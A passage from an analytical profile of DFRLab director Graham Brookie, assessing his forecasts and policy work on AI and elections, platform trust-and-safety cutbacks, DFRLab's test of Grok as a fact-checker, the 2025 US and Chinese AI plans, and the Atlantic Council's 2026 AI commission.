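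Brookie was less successful as a forecaster. He expected a contested result and saw a "high likelihood" that foreign actors would move on to direct interference, trying to mobilise Americans for protests or even violence. Because Trump won clearly, no dispute like that of 2020 followed, and the forecast was never properly tested.

### How much difference AI made

Jackson and Conroy based their assessment on nine interviews, a survey in which experts rated imaginary scenarios by likelihood and impact, and a forum in January 2024. The experts rated no scenario as both highly likely and highly damaging. They rated several as highly likely and moderately dangerous, including floods of AI-written clickbait, a late deepfake scandal and fabricated evidence of fraud.

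Jackson and Conroy mainly argue that distribution limits AI's effect, because AI can produce endless messages but people have limited time to read them. Political text messages seemed to work well in 2020, but by 2024 many voters treated them as spam. On persuasion, they cite a study in which AI-written headlines did slightly worse than human ones until a human editor lightly revised them. They make exceptions for emergencies, when false material can spread before reporters have checked it; small local races, which have few journalists left to expose a fake; and very close elections, which a few thousand votes can decide. They concluded that the risk was "more akin to a cancer than a heart attack", with a slow loss of public trust as the main danger.

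This was a survey of informed opinion, most of it collected before the campaign had properly begun. Simon and Altay (2025), writing after the elections, argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that predictions of AI upending the 2024 elections failed for reasons political scientists already knew. Most voters have long-standing loyalties, and people revise their opinions only a little in response to a new message. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, and nine further experiments got the same result. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertising from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates.

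If professional campaigns with billions of dollars can barely persuade voters, a foreign troll with a chatbot probably can't either. Simon and Altay think that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. The argument from campaign spending is strong against the claim about persuasion but weaker for something like the New Hampshire call, which tried to keep people at home rather than change their minds. One study they cite, of an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million voters, found small effects on turnout.

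They also think their reasons should make people sceptical of similar warnings about future elections. That goes further than the evidence allows. Their experiments tested ordinary campaigning, and the headline study that Jackson and Conroy cite used GPT-3, a model from 2020. Neither shows what a much more capable system could do in a long conversation with a voter.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows how much AI content there was. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics tried to build an archive of AI in political communications and found only 71 examples. The center's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* (2025) explains why. Political consultants submitted very little. Meta and Google labelled some AI-made advertisements but left the label out of the downloadable data, so assistants had to scroll through the advertisements looking for a small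 grey line of text. Three other archives also held fewer than 100 examples each. The researchers concluded that there was too little data to say whether AI had damaged the elections.

This objection rules out any confident statement about how often campaigns used AI, particularly in the local races that worried Jackson and Conroy. It weakens Simon and Altay's case on persuasion less, because that case rests on experiments with voters, not a count of deepfakes. The platforms could easily close part of the gap by adding a yes-or-no field to their advertising data to record whether an advertisement used AI, as the New York researchers asked them to do.

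## Platform cutbacks and AI policy, 2025 and 2026

DFRLab's investigations had long relied on companies and governments that had better evidence than the lab. Facebook supplied some of the evidence in the UReputation case, and the lab's 2024 tracker drew heavily on official American statements. From late 2022, both kinds of help became scarcer.

### Cuts at the platforms

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and laid off about half of its staff within days, including part of the trust and safety team. He said there was no choice while the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs that November and another 10,000 the following March, including some trust and safety staff.

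The cost argument is reasonable for a company losing money but much weaker for Meta, which made a profit of about $23 billion in 2022. Still, any harm the layoffs did to the public is difficult to show, because of the same lack of good measures that had troubled the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web.

Researchers also lost access to data. In February 2023 Twitter announced the end of free access to the interface that outside programs used to collect posts in bulk. In August 2024, less than three months before the American election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta argued that its replacement, the Content Library, offered more complete data, but academic and nonprofit researchers have to apply to use it, and most newsrooms don't qualify. This is a problem for a lab that answered charges of bias by saying that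 any reader could redo its searches.

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. He said they had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Meta would replace them with a version of X's Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree with each other rate them helpful.

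The free-speech argument has some merit, because many political claims are hard to call true or false, as the Election Integrity Partnership had found in 2020. But notes depend on agreement between opponents, which takes time and is least likely on the most divisive claims, so a rumour about voting could easily spread faster than its correction. Meta kept its rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, though, and most of the lab's joint cases with Facebook had rested on that rule rather than on fact-checking.

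### Grok as a fact-checker

Many X users now put questions to Grok, the site's built-in chatbot. DFRLab tested how well this works in June 2025, during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran. It analysed about 130,000 posts in several languages and looked at how Grok answered users who asked it to verify claims about the fighting.

One case was an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which had drawn millions of views. Grok gave very different answers to similar questions about it, sometimes within the same minute. It told one user that the airport had not been destroyed and another that strikes had damaged it. Some replies blamed a missile from Yemen, and others placed the invented airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also told users that a second AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, appeared to be real.

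The contradictions are the most useful part of the finding. Grok gave opposite answers to the same question, which shows it was unreliable whether or not a reader accepts the lab's own view of the video. The investigation covers one chatbot in the opening days of one war, when even good reporters had little information, and later versions may do better. It also doesn't measure how many people believed the replies. Still, when people use a tool to check a rumour, a false answer could do more damage than another copy of the rumour.

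### Cuts in Washington

The Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that had filed tickets with the 2020 partnership, closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its smaller successor in April 2025. He said the office had cost taxpayers more than $50 million a year and had worked to silence Americans. Attorney General Pam Bondi had disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force that February, citing more pressing priorities and the risk of politically motivated prosecutions.

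Rubio's censorship charge extends the dispute that followed the 2020 election. It has some merit where an office passed complaints about posts to a group in contact with platforms, but very little where officials told the public that a website was a Russian front, because such a warning adds information without removing anyone's speech. The government could have stopped the complaints and kept the warnings. It ended both when it closed the offices, and a tracker like DFRLab's now has fewer official findings to grade.

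Brookie raised the government cuts that July, but in a discussion of AI policy.

### The American and Chinese plans

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies and an end to what the White House called "ideological bias" in AI systems. In the Atlantic Council's collection of expert reactions, Brookie called the process behind the plan thorough and deliberative. He saw more continuity with the Biden administration than the rhetoric suggested, especially on infrastructure, chip manufacturing and the competition for talent. He wrote that the main break was in "governance and guardrails".

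He then asked three questions about carrying the plan out:

- Would a government that was cutting staff and budgets have enough expertise and money left? He mentioned the State Department's technology diplomats and the National Science Foundation.
- How would the administration use its power to reward states it considered aligned and cut funding to the others?
- Beyond selling American technology, how would the United States work with allies on norms for AI?

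The first question has held up best. In the same collection, his colleague Trey Herr pointed out that the plan called for countering China in international standards bodies just after the State Department had closed the office responsible for doing so. Two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who* (2025) made a similar complaint, calling the plan ambitious but vague.

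Brookie's praise for the process is less convincing. He cited officials' claim that they had taken in more than 10,000 public comments, "especially" from American industry. Many comments from the companies a policy will affect are weak evidence that the policy is balanced.

He also left out the part of the plan closest to his own career, the administration's proposal to remove references to misinformation from the government's guidance on managing AI risks. Raul Brens Jr., who directs the Council's GeoTech Center, criticised the plan for dismissing misinformation and said this would wear down relations with partners abroad. Brookie's passage is short, and he may well have left the point to a colleague, but Brens's criticism can't be attributed to Brookie.

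China published its AI plan three days after the American one. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI*, Brookie wrote that the Chinese plan was narrower, with thirteen points on international governance and standards. He thought its cooperative language concealed a larger aim of replacing the current international order with one "centered on state control, increasingly through technology".

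He asserted this in one sentence and gave no evidence for it there. Two colleagues filled in some of the argument. Kenton Thibaut of DFRLab described years of Chinese work to win developing countries' votes in United Nations bodies, backed by ready-made AI packages from Huawei, often with financing and training. That shows how China could gain influence over the rules, but not that it plans to replace the whole order. Iria Puyosa explained that China's offer appeals even to governments with no interest in Beijing's ideology because China talks about development, whereas dominance is the theme of the American plan. If she is right, warnings about state control will not win these countries over unless the United States also offers them something they need.

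The experts disagreed about whether to treat AI development as a race. Herr asked what the goal of the supposed race was, and doubted that anyone could say when it had been won. Mark Scott saw possible cooperation on technical standards and on shared data in fields such as public health. Brookie mostly accepted the language of competition, and wrote in July that American success depended on an AI industry that improves faster than its rivals.

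### What he expects of AI

Brookie has said less about what AI itself can do. For the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, published about three years after ChatGPT's launch, he said that AI "cannot produce new information" but can find insights and trends that would take people much longer to see.

This was wrong when he said it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain matrices, or grids of numbers, in fewer steps than a well-known method from 1969. That procedure was not in its training data. Brookie's claim would be more defensible if he meant only that a chatbot can't witness an event, which does limit its use for checking the news.

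In the same feature, he called it "highly likely" that people would achieve artificial general intelligence, but gave no firm date. He added that this would not necessarily mean rule by killer robots. His DFRLab colleague Emerson Brooking was more doubtful about the pace of progress and expected it to reach something like a ceiling soon.

### The AI commission

Brookie's largest piece of AI policy work is the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI*, published in June 2026 by a commission that had met since October 2025. He was the commission's executive director and one of the report's three editors. He signed the opening note with the two co-chairs and co-wrote the introduction, the overall findings and the closing chapter on geopolitics. The findings are collective, and the commission asked readers not to attribute them to any one member, so they may differ from what Brookie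 would have written alone.

Fifteen of the nineteen commissioners came from businesses. Two of these businesses were a law firm and a consulting group, and the rest were companies such as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Anthropic. The Mozilla Foundation was the only nonprofit represented apart from the Council itself. Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress served as honorary co-chairs. The Council again cited its policy of keeping control over its conclusions. That policy was written for donors, and it does little to address the problem that a consensus among AI companies is unlikely to include anything most of them would dislike.

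Brookie wrote the chapter of findings with Tess deBlanc-Knowles. Their central argument is that the United States can't compete in AI without public trust. They cite surveys in which 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with 79 to 84 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. In another poll, 60 percent of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully. They argue that people will resist AI if they see it mainly as a threat, and that national goals will stall as a result.

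The polls are better evidence of distrust than of its effect. American companies still made the most capable models, according to the commission's own chapter on innovation, so distrust had not stopped them. Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles also cite a survey of Americans aged 14 to 29 in which more than half used AI daily or weekly while their hope about it fell and their anger rose, so people evidently keep using technology they resent. Distrust might matter more in politics, if voters oppose data centres or demand strict laws, but then the remedy depends on whether their complaints are justified. Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles call the public's concerns real, but they also ask officials and companies to demonstrate AI's "net positive impact", which assumes that the impact is positive.

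The chapter lists concerns about jobs, children, energy bills, the environment, and catastrophic or uncontrolled warfare. It omits false information and elections, which is surprising for a chapter about trust and democracy by the head of DFRLab.

The commission favoured a lasting federal framework for regulating AI that would sort uses by risk, set rules for data and transparency, and require some system for reporting incidents. Coley Felt and Ryan Pan wrote the governance chapter. The commission described its recommendations as "directional rather than prescriptive", which probably made agreement easier but makes it harder to tell later whether anyone followed them.

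Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles wrote that putting AI to good use across society deserves as much priority as building more powerful models, and that a country which cares only about out-inventing its rivals could fall behind. They made an exception for security. Recent models had shown how much AI could change hacking, and the two argued that the United States had to keep its lead to give governments and companies time to strengthen their defences.

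### The slowdown and the midterms

Three months later, on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development as a different way to buy time, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Their statements came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, described the obstacles as competition at home and with China, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. The labs could slow down on their own at any time, but their proposals depended on rivals doing the same and, to some extent, on government rules.

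A slowdown is compatible with the commission's argument for keeping the lead only if China slows too, or if the American lead is big enough that the United States can lose some of it. The commission had warned in June that competitors were closing the gap faster than expected. That makes a slowdown by American labs alone look risky, but it is also a reason to seek an agreement with China while the United States still has a lead to bargain with.

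Brookie's own view of the slowdown is unclear. The Atlantic Council published *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) on 14 September. It also published *Experts react* (2026), on the Democrats' sweep of the midterms that November. Both are the work of several experts, and the Council's staff page for Brookie lists them under the byline "Atlantic Council experts". The listing connects him with the two pieces, but it doesn't show whether he supported or opposed a slowdown, or whether he said anything about AI in the midterm campaign.
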